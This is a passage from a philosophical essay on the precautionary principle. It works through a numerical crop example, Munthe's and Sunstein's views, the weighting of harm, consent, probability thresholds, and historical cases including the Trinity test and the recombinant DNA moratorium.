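A field trial may release the harm it is meant to detect, which is worse than using up its sample. Suppose that a trial lets a harmful crop escape with probability *s*. This adds to the expected loss only in the 4% of cases where the crop is harmful and the test would have stopped it, because harmful crops that pass the test reach the fields anyway. With a harm of 1,000, the added expected loss is 40*s*. One trial is still better than selling the crop untested unless *s* is above about 55%. The threshold is this high because selling a harmful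 crop releases it for certain.

The margin disappears when the harm is 100,000. If the first trial has even a 1% chance of letting a harmful crop escape, it adds an expected loss of about 50, more than the 29.40 that all four tests together were worth. The company should then abstain unless it can find a safer way to learn, perhaps by studying sterile plants.

### Misleading tests

Even a good test will sometimes mislead. In the example, there is a 1% chance that the technology is harmful and passes the test. Good's result allows for this because it is about what people can expect on average, given their own view of the test's reliability, which may be wrong.

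Suppose a regulator is about to refuse Agnes's crop, which has a 20% chance of being harmful. The company offers the regulator a test, which she believes flags 80% of harmful crops and 10% of safe ones. When the crop passes, she lowers the probability of harm to about 5% and approves it, calculating an expected value of about 33. But if the test actually flags harmful and safe crops equally often, passing it is no evidence of safety. The probability of harm is still 20%, and approving the crop has an expected value of 72 − 200 = −128. The regulator would have done better to refuse the crop without testing it, although the test looked worthwhile. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence about the test itself, such as how often it flags crops already known to be harmful.

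Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which a person can foresee that the evidence will mislead her. A clock has one hand, which points to one of 60 unmarked positions, and she can see where it points only to within one position either way. She may bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Before looking, she should refuse both, since each has a 50% chance of winning. If the hand is at 53 and she looks, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. She would lose in the same way at any other position, so it is better not to look.

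The case works only if she cannot tell exactly what her evidence is. If she knew that she had narrowed the position to 52, 53 and 54, she could work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers dispute this description of seeing, and claim only that Good's rule is not a platitude if it depends on how that dispute is settled. Their claim seems right, but the case is probably of little use to regulators. Skyrms makes explicit a more practical assumption, that whoever sees the result will respond to it sensibly. If a minister will approve the crop whatever the trial shows, the trial has no value for this decision.

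### Findings that others can misuse

Good's proof is about one decision-maker, who can always ignore what she learns but can't stop other people from using it once it is public. Bostrom calls the dangers of spreading true information "information hazards". In 2018, for instance, a Canadian team published the method it had used to rebuild horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. The team hoped for a better vaccine, but critics feared that the method would help someone recreate smallpox.

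In the example, one test raises the expected value from 45 to 66.95. If publishing the results also creates a chance of about 2.2% that somebody will deliberately cause a loss of 1,000, that cancels the gain. Researchers could publish their conclusion and keep the method secret, but then fewer outsiders could check whether the test is any good. Letting independent inspectors see the method in confidence may be the best compromise, although each additional reader could leak it.

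### Collingridge's dilemma

Some effects show up only after many people have used a technology for a long time. David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), described the resulting dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what is wrong with it. By the time they know, whole industries and ways of life depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. He cited a British Royal Commission from the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

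The dilemma is worse when changing course late would cause a larger loss. If a company could recall its crop and repair all the damage for a total loss of *R*, selling at once and watching what happens would be worth 95 − 0.05*R*. This is better than the 66.95 from testing once if *R* is below 561, but with a loss of 1,000 it is better to test first. Developers can therefore ease the dilemma by finding better early tests or by making the technology easier to withdraw. Collingridge put more faith in the second approach and wanted people to prefer decisions they could later correct with little loss.

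Collingridge may have exaggerated how often early knowledge is missing. Public health scientists warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, soon after companies began adding it, but most countries took half a century or more to act. He was right, though, that a technology is hard to remove once everybody relies on it.

### When the possible harm has no limit

If the harm is 100,000, four tests are best. If it is 100 million, nine are best, but the expected value is only about 1.1. Above roughly 144 million, no number of tests makes the technology worth using, and a tenth test would use up the whole benefit. If the harm is unlimited, no finite number of tests is enough, even if testing never uses up the benefit, because a harmful technology still has a 0.2ⁿ chance of passing *n* tests, and any chance of an unlimited loss outweighs any limited gain.

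The company can escape from this by abstaining, but society often can't, because some threats, such as a large asteroid heading for Earth, exist whatever anybody does. Abstaining from a technology may also leave people exposed to a disaster it would have prevented. Munthe's *The Price of Precaution* gives space travel as an example. Settling other planets might be humanity's last chance of rescue, but the effort could use up every available resource and still achieve nothing.

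Munthe calls this the black hole challenge. An ultimate harm, in his usage, is the loss of everything or almost everything that has value. It need not be human extinction, since someone who values ecosystems for their own sake could describe an ultimate harm to them. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. Every real decision involves a knowledge gap, so people need a reason to stop investigating and decide.
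2. With ordinary risks, a decision eventually matters more than further certainty. Institutions can then set a stopping point, as drug regulators do when they list the evidence they require, without proving that it is exactly the right one.
3. The worse a possible harm is, the more reason there is to investigate it, even if it is remote and vague.
4. Nothing seems to matter more than avoiding an ultimate harm, so the point at which deciding matters more than further certainty never comes.
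5. Each existential risk therefore seems to justify spending everything on investigating and managing it.

Two obvious ways to decide when to stop gathering information do not help much. Steel requires people to achieve a given level of precaution at the lowest cost, but Munthe objects that this doesn't determine the level. People could also calculate the value of information, but Munthe replies that this shows only that some gaps are harmless, because closing them wouldn't change the decision, and leaves most gaps unresolved. To judge whether more evidence would change a decision, people must already have a standard for good decisions, and that standard must also settle how much to spend on evidence. The numerical example gives a clear stopping point only because somebody has assigned a number to every loss.

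The fourth step is the weakest. In the example, a harm 1,000 times larger raises the best number of tests only from four to nine, because each test removes four-fifths of the remaining danger. An enormous but finite harm can therefore justify a moderate amount of research if the research works well. But nobody can count on such regular progress when the threat is vague, and years of work may barely change the probability. If people regard the harm as infinitely bad, diminishing returns give them no reason to stop researching.

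### The comparison with Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God. If God exists, belief may bring eternal happiness and disbelief eternal torment, and these stakes outweigh any earthly sacrifice religion requires, however unlikely it is that God exists. In two 2015 blog posts, Munthe argued that advocates of work on existential risk reason in the same way, and that they should either explain where they would stop insuring against the end of humanity or accept Pascal's conclusion too and take up religion.

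Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, answered in a book the following year. By Munthe's account, Häggström began with the familiar objection that different religions make incompatible demands, so the wager favours none of them. Munthe replied that people can also imagine countless ways for the world to end. He argued that either these possibilities cancel out too, or people should spend all their money on preventing the first one they think of and, by the same logic, walk into the first church they pass and stay there praying.

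Munthe's reply is too quick. Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that a tiny chance of a fantastic reward can be discounted if there are many symmetric possibilities. A mugger may promise such a reward in return for a wallet, but for all anyone knows, somebody else may reward people who keep their wallets. Many religious threats and far-fetched disasters may cancel out in this way. The risk from asteroids does not, because astronomers have evidence that large ones have hit the Earth, and nobody has comparable evidence that looking for them makes an impact more likely. Häggström can therefore explain why asteroids deserve attention and the mugger doesn't, though he has still not said how much to spend on asteroids.

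Häggström also objected that the probabilities in Pascal's argument have much less support than those of existential risks. Munthe answered that any minimum standard of probability or evidence is arbitrary unless somebody can justify it. He found it odd to dismiss terrible dangers for being uncertain, because the case for worrying about existential risk is that even uncertain dangers matter if they are terrible enough. To set a minimum standard of evidence, people would also have to decide how much effort to put into clarifying vague threats, which was the original problem.

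Häggström's last defence was that he wants only a moderate amount of research, and he believed most other advocates do too. Munthe doubted this, since Bostrom has called for making existential risk a global priority. Even if it is true, the advocates have to explain why an ultimate harm justifies only moderate spending, which seems to be Munthe's best point. Häggström's modest demand may well be reasonable, but the size of the harm alone cannot justify it.

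### Munthe's two ways out

Munthe's theoretical solution is to look for a "good enough" option. For example, ten options might range from using a technology at once to never using it, with increasing amounts of investigation in between. If one of the middle options is good enough, options with less investigation are irresponsible, and options with more investigation require more sacrifice than people can easily justify. The people in charge should carry out the investigation in the good enough option and then decide, knowing that they could have learned more.

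Munthe rejects the idea that what counts as good enough depends on the choices available, so that there is always a reasonable compromise. If people already live to 300, and a risky treatment might extend that to 400 or 500, every option is better than good enough, and hardly any additional risk is worth taking. If the choice is between lifespans of 30, 40 and 50, none is good enough. An ultimate harm also dominates the range of outcomes so completely that the only acceptable compromise would be to spend everything on avoiding it.

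Munthe therefore prefers an absolute standard, under which further precaution becomes drastically harder to justify beyond a certain point, whatever is at stake. People would not have to close public services or give up clean drinking water to pay for an escape into space. This conclusion is sensible, but Munthe admits that he has not worked out what the standard is, so a critic could say that he has described the answer he wants but not yet argued for it.

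Munthe's pragmatic solution is based on how people behave. They are reluctant to start a large, vague project unless it has a concrete plan with conditions for ending it, and once they start, they keep finding reasons to go on. Without limits set in advance, they will probably ignore existential risks altogether and spend too much on lesser ones. Munthe compares rules for precaution to rules for passwords. Requiring very complicated passwords makes people less secure because they write them down, but letting everyone use the same simple password gives no protection.

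Munthe slightly prefers the pragmatic solution because it is less demanding. Defenders of a theory of "good enough" have to identify the right point and persuade people to accept it, and he expects any such theory to be controversial. A practical limit can be somewhat arbitrary as long as it works reasonably well. However, he offers no studies of the two tendencies and relies on readers to recognise them.

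His position is also in some tension with his earlier claim that institutional stopping points lose their plausibility when the harm is ultimate. He would presumably answer that these limits serve the fight against existential risk because people would not take part without them. That is a good reason to announce a limit at the start, but a weaker reason to obey it if the danger still looks serious when the limit is reached, because by then people have already taken part.

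The search for asteroids is a fairly good example of what he has in mind. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years, and it succeeded a few years late. By then Congress had set another target, 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020, which NASA missed. NASA knew what to look for and when it would have to report back, even though Congress did not derive these figures from a theory of how much safety is enough.

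## How much precaution is enough

The search for asteroids costs little and endangers nobody, so it hardly matters that Congress set its targets somewhat arbitrarily. Most precautions cost more, and the people who pay for them, or go without something because of them, can fairly ask why this much precaution is right rather than more or less.

### The price of precaution

The price of precaution, as Munthe calls it, has three parts. A precaution uses money and time that people could have spent on more certain benefits. It may bring its own risks and harms, such as injury to the animals in a safety trial. And while people investigate or abstain, they go without the benefits of the activity.

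In the numerical example, using the technology at once has an expected benefit of 95 and an expected loss of 50. One test cuts the expected loss to 10, but it also cuts the expected benefit by 18.05, to 76.95. Running the test accounts for 9.5 of this reduction, and false alarms account for the other 8.55. If the test is a field trial with a 1% chance of letting a harmful crop escape, that risk adds an expected harm of 0.4. Safeguards reduce the expected loss by as much as the test does but lower the expected benefit by only 10.85, while abstaining gives up the full 95.

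### The paralysis objection

If precautions carry risks, a principle that forbids risky actions may forbid the precautions too. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called the strong form "literally paralyzing" for this reason. The version he attacks, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires regulators to act on any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. A country that followed this rule could not run nuclear power stations, because one might melt down. But it also could not close them if that meant burning more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate.

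The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm made a related argument in 2002 about extending the human lifespan. Munthe counts them among the critics who think the precautionary principle can avoid paradox only by becoming so rigid that it ignores the downsides of precaution and any scientific evidence about which option is more dangerous. A regulator who followed such a rule would consider the people a life-extending drug might kill, but not those who would die sooner without it.

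Defenders answer that hardly anyone holds the principle Sunstein attacks. In his article for the Cato Institute, Sunstein describes the strong version as not limited to serious or irreversible damage, whereas most versions are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall also replies that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. The encyclopedia supports this with a European collection of case studies from 2001, but the collection's editors were looking for early warnings that regulators had ignored, so it was bound to contain many cases in which inaction was the greater danger.

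Randall's reply works against the most extreme version, but it does not help a regulator whose options all carry a severe danger, as with Munthe's crop. She needs a way to compare the dangers, and a principle that only specifies when to worry does not provide one.

### Why efficiency is not enough

Steel's consistency requirement rules out any precaution that the same principle also forbids. Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, objects that the requirement tests precautions rather than versions of the principle. A version that forbade every possible precaution would pass, even though it would never justify anything. Munthe therefore adds that a plausible version must not systematically forbid every option. He thinks the two requirements are compatible, and they seem to be.

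Steel's other requirement, efficiency, is that people choose the cheapest of the consistent precautions. In the example, either the safeguards or one test would cut the expected loss from 50 to 10, so the safeguards are efficient because they are cheaper. A second test would cut the expected loss to 2 and raise the total price to 33.44. Efficiency does not help decide whether this further reduction is worth having, because it applies only to the choice between ways of reaching a given level of safety. Munthe objected to the requirement for this reason.

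Under Munthe's account of proportionality, people must compare all the available options, including carrying on as before, and may take a serious risk only for a substantial chance of benefit. They must also revisit the decision when new evidence or a better alternative appears. Munthe complains that many regulators instead check each new product against a fixed safety level, without asking how dangerous the existing practice is. He suspects that people overestimate the safety of technologies they are used to. If a new crop is safer than an old one, a regulator may have as good a reason to phase out the old one as to approve the new one, although farmers who rely on the old crop will probably resist.

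Munthe also requires people to apply their reasons to all similar cases. If someone argues that a technology should be exempt from safety rules because its benefits could be large, they would have to exempt new medicines and workplace chemicals too.

These requirements exclude both recklessness and endless caution, but they allow many levels of precaution in between, as Munthe accepts. To narrow that range, people need to decide how much a possible harm should count against a possible benefit.

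### Giving harm extra weight

The simplest answer is to give a unit of harm the same weight as a unit of benefit. Sunstein takes roughly this view in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), where he recommends balancing costs against benefits as the principled alternative to precaution. Munthe calls this position risk neutrality and regards it as the minimum that responsible people owe to others. He thinks even this minimum might require more precaution than many societies now take.

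A more cautious decision-maker can give harm extra weight. If the weight of evil is *w*, an option with expected benefit *B* and expected loss *H* is worth

*B* − *w* × *H*

Risk neutrality is the case where *w* = 1. At *w* = 3, an expected loss of 10 cancels an expected benefit of 30.

Munthe supports a weight above 1 for losses by comparing two lotteries. One gives a person an even chance of winning or losing €1, and the other an even chance of winning or losing €10,000. Both have an expected value of zero, but most people would not consider them equivalent. With a weight of 2, the small lottery is worth −€0.50 and the large one −€5,000, which fits that judgment.

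However, economists can explain the same reaction without giving harm extra weight. Losing €10,000 may force someone out of her home, while winning it pays for a better car, so the unweighted loss is already larger than the gain. Munthe also replaces the money with moral stakes, and compares the risk of breaking a minor promise with the risk of murdering a friend. But the benefit of not murdering a friend is hardly as large as the harm of murdering one, so the gamble would be terrible even with no extra weight on harm (*w* = 1). The lotteries are good evidence against judging gambles by sums of money alone, but weaker evidence for weighting harm.

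A better argument for the weight is that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. Stephen John has argued that governments have a stronger duty not to harm their citizens than to do them good. This makes sense of a weight above 1 when a company endangers its neighbours' land to increase its profits. It is less clear what it implies for Munthe's crop, because he points out that ending a harmful activity can count as a benefit, and withholding a benefit as a harm. If the benefit of 100 consists of damage that present farming would otherwise do, it deserves the extra weight as well. Using the crop at once is then worth

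95*w* − 50*w* = 45*w*

The same factor multiplies the value of every other option, so the weight doesn't affect the choice. For it to matter, someone would have to argue that a harm from the new crop is worse than an equal harm from the old farming, perhaps because the regulator would cause the first but only allow the second to continue.

Munthe does not propose a figure for *w*, but British safety practice gives some idea of what people have thought reasonable. Guidance on the "grossly disproportionate" test cites evidence from the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station suggesting that a precaution could reasonably cost about twice the value of the harm it prevented where the risk to the public was low, and about ten times where it was high.

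Some supporters of precaution would rather treat evidence of danger as stronger than it would otherwise seem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harris and Holm object that this would distort people's beliefs in the long run. John replies that science done for regulators aims to avoid harm, so it can have different standards from science that aims at truth. But a regulator who gives extra weight to the harm itself doesn't need two standards, because she can report honestly that the chance of harm is 5% and explain separately why she treats the loss as three times as important as an equal gain.

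### When a good enough alternative exists

A fixed weight may be too crude. Munthe considered letting the weight rise with the size of the possible harm, but he notes that this would make the largest threats dominate decisions even more than they already do. He prefers what he calls relative progressiveness, in which the weight depends on the alternatives. If one option is already good enough, the more serious risks of the other options count for more. For example, doctors should ask for much better evidence about a new drug if a decent treatment already exists.

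Suppose a country with failing harvests uses a weight of 1, while a country whose farms already feed everyone uses a weight of 5. The hungry country should plant the new crop with safeguards, which is worth 84.15 − 10 = 74.15. For the well-fed country, planting with safeguards is worth 34.15 but testing twice is worth 51.56, so it should wait for the tests. Neither country is mistaken about the crop. The well-fed country does not have to keep its present farming, because having a good enough alternative to the crop raises the standard for taking risks but does not rule them out.

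Munthe argues that desperate circumstances justify less precaution only if nobody else can provide and pay for a safer solution. If a richer country can, it takes on the duty to pay for precaution, which it might do by funding the tests or supplying a safer crop. This is his answer to the worry that poor people would be given the most dangerous technologies. It is an attractive feature of his theory, though it would place a heavy burden on richer countries.

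A more serious difficulty is that a tiny change can reverse the decision. If a slightly better harvest made the hungry country's farming good enough, the weight would jump from 1 to 5. A weight that rose gradually would avoid the jump, but then being good enough would have no special significance. It's also unclear whose circumstances count. The hungry country's neighbours may have plenty of food but could lose their land if the crop spreads.

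### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argued that people should take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gave three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when a precaution costs money now and helps only in the distant future, and the probability of a catastrophe may be unknown.

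Only the last of these has to go beyond expected value. The other two require calculating it properly and acting on the result. Suppose officials put the loss from a failed crop at 1,000 because they count only the ruined fields, but food riots and a collapse in trade would bring it to 3,000. A risk-neutral regulator who corrects the figure will make the same choices as someone who multiplies the old figure by 3. People who see no reason to count harm more heavily than benefit can therefore accept Sunstein's principle.

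The principle is less definite when probabilities are missing. If regulators should prepare for the worst case whatever it costs, the rule is close to maximin and has the same problems. If they should prepare only up to some reasonable cost, they still need to know what cost is reasonable. Sunstein has probably identified the cases where ordinary cost-benefit analysis is most likely to go wrong, but that doesn't settle how large the correction should be.

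### Fair risks and consent

None of these standards accounts for who bears the risk. Hansson, who devised the case of the dying lake, objects that cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them or whether anyone chose the risk. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues more broadly that a model based only on probabilities and utilities leaves out much that is essential about risk.

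Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. An absolute right would make ordinary life impossible, so he allows exposure if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. In road traffic, for example, drivers endanger one another, but each also gets to drive, and people who never drive still benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

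The crop fails this test if the company keeps the whole benefit and the neighbours bear the whole loss. Suppose there are 1,000 neighbours, each of whom would lose 1 if the crop is harmful. To compensate them for a 5% chance of harm, the company would have to promise each neighbour at least 0.053 if the crop is safe (0.05 ÷ 0.95), a total of about 53 out of its benefit of 100. If safeguards cut the chance of harm to 1%, it would owe them only about 10 out of its benefit of 85. A cautious neighbour may want more, and nobody can compensate someone the crop has killed. Still, the calculation suggests that making a technology safer can make it much easier to share its benefits fairly.

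It might seem simpler to ask the neighbours for their consent. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, bases his ethics of risk on each person's right not to be exposed to relevant harms, while also recognizing the rights of those whose actions impose risks. With a handful of neighbours, the company can negotiate. With a catastrophic risk, the people exposed may include everyone alive. If each of a million people is 99.99% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that they all agree is

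0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

which is effectively zero. Anyone who holds out could also demand a large payment for agreeing, whatever he really thinks of the risk.

Giving everybody a veto would also bring back the paralysis objection. People harmed by present farming may never have agreed to it, so they could veto continuing it while others veto the new crop. Future generations cannot agree to either option.

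People who accept that unanimous consent is impossible have proposed substitutes. The Wingspread statement calls for an open, informed and democratic process that includes those who may be affected. A vote gives them influence, but the losing side has not consented, and a national vote leaves out foreigners who share the danger. For future generations, the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon suggests that the living should not impose conditions on later people that they could not accept themselves. Hansson's criterion replaces each person's agreement with a reason to agree. It is more practical than a universal veto, but it works only if somebody other than the company judges whether the arrangement is to the neighbours' advantage.

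### Which dangers deserve attention

Regulators can't compare the options for every imaginable danger, so they need an entry threshold for deciding which technologies to scrutinize. Munthe describes several proposals. One is to ignore very unlikely harms, and another is to consider only how bad the harm would be. A third combines likelihood and severity, so that regulators examine nuclear power stations because an accident would be grave, though unlikely, and leave alone an activity that is likely to do only trivial damage.

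A lower threshold makes precaution more burdensome, because more technologies have to go through review. But a technology that crosses the threshold can still be approved. Munthe therefore thinks the threshold can be rigid even though the later decision has to be flexible.

The philosophical paper *Big bang, low bar* (2023) offers its title as a slogan for the idea that a larger possible harm needs a lower bar for taking the risk seriously. Expected value gives the idea a simple form. If a first look costs *c* and would prevent a harm of size *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of harm is above *c*/*L*. For a cost of 1 and a harm of 1,000, that is one in 1,000. For a harm of a million, it is one in a million. (The bar should be higher if the look might miss the danger.)

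If the formula is taken literally, a regulator can never ignore a probability merely because it is tiny, since a large enough harm can always make up for it. Many people think there must be a cut-off below which a risk is *de minimis*, or too small to bother with. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. He reasoned that since such a man does not worry about dying before tomorrow, nobody should worry about anything less likely. A cut-off also prevents a mugger's vast but unbelievable promises from dominating a calculation.

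But any cut-off creates an odd jump in the expected loss that regulators count. Suppose that they ignore any risk with a probability below one in a million, and that a disaster would cause a loss of 10 billion. They count an expected loss of 11,000 if the probability is 1.1 in a million, but nothing if it is 0.9 in a million, although the expected loss is then still 9,000.

The result can also depend on how an analyst describes the danger. They could divide the 5% chance of harm from the crop into 100,000 separate scenarios, each with a probability of one in two million. Every scenario would fall below the cut-off, so the analyst would ignore a serious danger. Regulators can prevent this by applying the cut-off to an activity's total chance of causing disaster over its lifetime. That does not remove the jump, and it doesn't explain why the cut-off should be one in a million rather than one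 in a billion.

A probability cut-off is easier to defend as a way to ration attention than as a claim that improbable deaths do not matter. A regulator with 20 staff cannot examine every risk, and a rough cut-off will save time. But if a reliable scientist brings good evidence of a danger just below the cut-off and a cheap way to remove it, the regulator has no reason to turn the scientist away.

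### Comparing the options

In the numerical example, the result depends heavily on the weight of evil. The expected loss includes the harm from any technology that the tests miss or the safeguards fail to stop.

| Option | Price of precaution | Value with harm weighted by *w* | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 | *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use now | 0 | 95 − 50*w* | 45 | −55 | −405 |
| Mitigate | 10.85 | 84.15 − 10*w* | **74.15** | 54.15 | −15.85 |
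| Test once | 18.05 | 76.95 − 10*w* | 66.95 | 46.95 | −23.05 |
| Test twice | 33.44 | 61.56 − 2*w* | 59.56 | **55.56** | **41.56** |
| Abstain | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mitigation is best at a weight of 1, and testing twice overtakes it when

84.15 − 10*w* = 61.56 − 2*w*

which gives a weight of about 2.8. Abstaining becomes the best of these options only above a weight of about 31. Under maximin, people should abstain whatever the weight.

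Two regulators who accept all these figures may still disagree because one gives harm a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 5. The first will choose mitigation and the second will choose two tests. A greenhouse trial can't resolve this, since they already agree about what the crop might do. They need to argue about whether harming people is worse than failing to help them, or whether the present crop is good enough. They don't need to agree on an exact weight, because regulators with weights of 4 and 8 would both choose two tests.

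Other disagreements look like disputes about values but are about facts. Suppose a third regulator is risk-neutral but thinks the safeguards would leave a 2% chance of harm instead of 1%. Mitigation is then worth only 63.3, so she would prefer one test, which is worth 66.95. She gives harm no extra weight, although her opponents may call her timid. She prefers the test because she doubts the safeguards, and evidence about how well they work could change her mind.

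Some choices do not depend on the exact weight. Using the technology at once is best only if *w* is below about 0.27, which gives a harm to other people little more than a quarter of the weight of an equal benefit. Few people would openly defend that. Anyone who wants to go ahead without precautions must therefore dispute the figures, perhaps by claiming that the danger is much smaller than 5% or that the safeguards reduce the benefit by far more than 15. Testing once is never the best option here, because mitigation leaves the same expected loss and a larger benefit.

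People can also disagree because one has thought of an option that the other has missed. The table leaves out the option of testing the technology once and then using it with safeguards if it passes. If the safeguards still prevent four disasters out of five, this option is worth about 64.7 − 2*w*. It leaves the same expected loss as testing twice and keeps more of the benefit, so it is better at every weight. Two regulators could disagree about whether a second test is worth the benefit it gives up, even though both should prefer a single test with safeguards.

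The loss of 1,000 combines facts and values. Ecologists can estimate how much land the crop would ruin and how many people would go hungry, but they cannot discover by experiment how bad it is for a species to disappear, or how many lost harvests equal one death. If officials settle these questions privately and publish only the total, the public may mistake a moral judgement for a measurement. Officials would do better to publish the physical estimates separately, so that people who reject the officials' values can recalculate the total with their own.

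## Four past decisions compared

The regulators in the numerical example mostly know the probability of harm and argue about how to weigh it. Scientists who have faced a possible catastrophe have usually known much less. In July 1945, physicists tested an atomic bomb that some of them had feared might ignite the atmosphere. In 1974, biologists paused certain genetic engineering experiments. From 1999, physicists defended two particle colliders against claims that the machines could destroy the Earth. In 2024, a group of biologists asked everyone, including themselves, not to build a new kind of organism.

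The first three decisions led to no disaster, but this is poor evidence that they were good ones. If a gamble has a 1% chance of ending humanity, 99 out of 100 societies that take it will survive to admire their own judgement. Survival is also weak evidence about the size of the danger. Someone who starts out thinking that a danger is equally likely to be 1% or nil should afterwards put the probability that it was 1% at

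0.99 / (0.99 + 1) ≈ 49.7%

which is hardly lower than before. As with Agnes's crop, the verdict has to depend on what the decision-makers knew, or could have found out, at the time.

### The Trinity test

At very high temperatures, light atomic nuclei fuse and release energy. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley that an atomic explosion might start this process in the air. If fusing nitrogen heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's later remark that it would be better to "accept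 the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the best-known answer in Los Alamos report LA-602. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with what the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they did not know a figure, they exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was then considering. The three physicists still called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

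LA-602 dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, overlooks this when he describes the project as going ahead in spite of the report's last sentence. The decision to test should be judged by what the physicists had worked out by July 1945. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, recalled in a 1991 interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Teller had asked Konopinski at Los Alamos to study whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and that Konopinski's work settled the question. Konopinski and Teller apparently also wrote an unpublished report in 1943.

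Teller sounded less certain in October 1945, when he told Enrico Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists' conclusions had then depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to play up the earlier uncertainty. But Wiescher and Langanke also write that nobody could rule out ignition before the test. Häggström therefore seems right about the main point, even though he has the date wrong. The people in charge had strong reasons to think the air would not burn, but they did not have proof.

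Popular accounts often put the risk at three in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, traces the figure to an interview that Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck in the 1950s. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the test if the chance of catastrophe exceeded that figure, and the calculations came out slightly lower. But LA-602 contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe answered through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

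Compton never corrected Buck, so the figure may at least show how much risk he thought tolerable. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million means an expected loss of some 7,000 lives. The war in Asia was probably killing that many people every few days, so on those numbers, shortening it even slightly could have justified the risk of the test. The risk is much harder to justify if the loss of all future generations is also counted.

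The physicists gathered information and then went ahead. The calculations took a few theorists' time, whereas a long delay might have prolonged the war. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes a strict timetable for producing the bombs before the war ended. But Compton's comparison with Nazi rule no longer applied, because Germany had surrendered in May. Going ahead seems defensible on the physics, but the procedure was poor because people inside a secret project judged the safety of their own work, and nobody outside it could question their assumptions or say how much risk was acceptable.

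### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that if the bacterium escaped, it might spread cancer. Nobody knew how likely this was, and Berg postponed the experiment.

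In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to draw up guidelines, and proposed an international meeting. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the moratorium.

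The meeting took place seven months later at Asilomar in California, with about 140 people attending, most of them biologists. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous, and to keep postponing the most hazardous ones. The NIH turned this into detailed rules in June 1976. Laboratories had to meet one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For most of the work, the response had thus changed from postponement to mitigation.

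That research soon made the danger look smaller. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease reviewed the evidence at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested the original fear fairly directly by putting DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The mice hardly ever became infected, although the virus itself infects them easily. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979 and exempted most experiments within a few years.

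The pause lasted seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment, which was a small sacrifice to avoid a possible epidemic of cancer. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later dismissed the whole affair as an overreaction, but in 1974 nobody had done the mouse experiment or reviewed the evidence on the laboratory strain.

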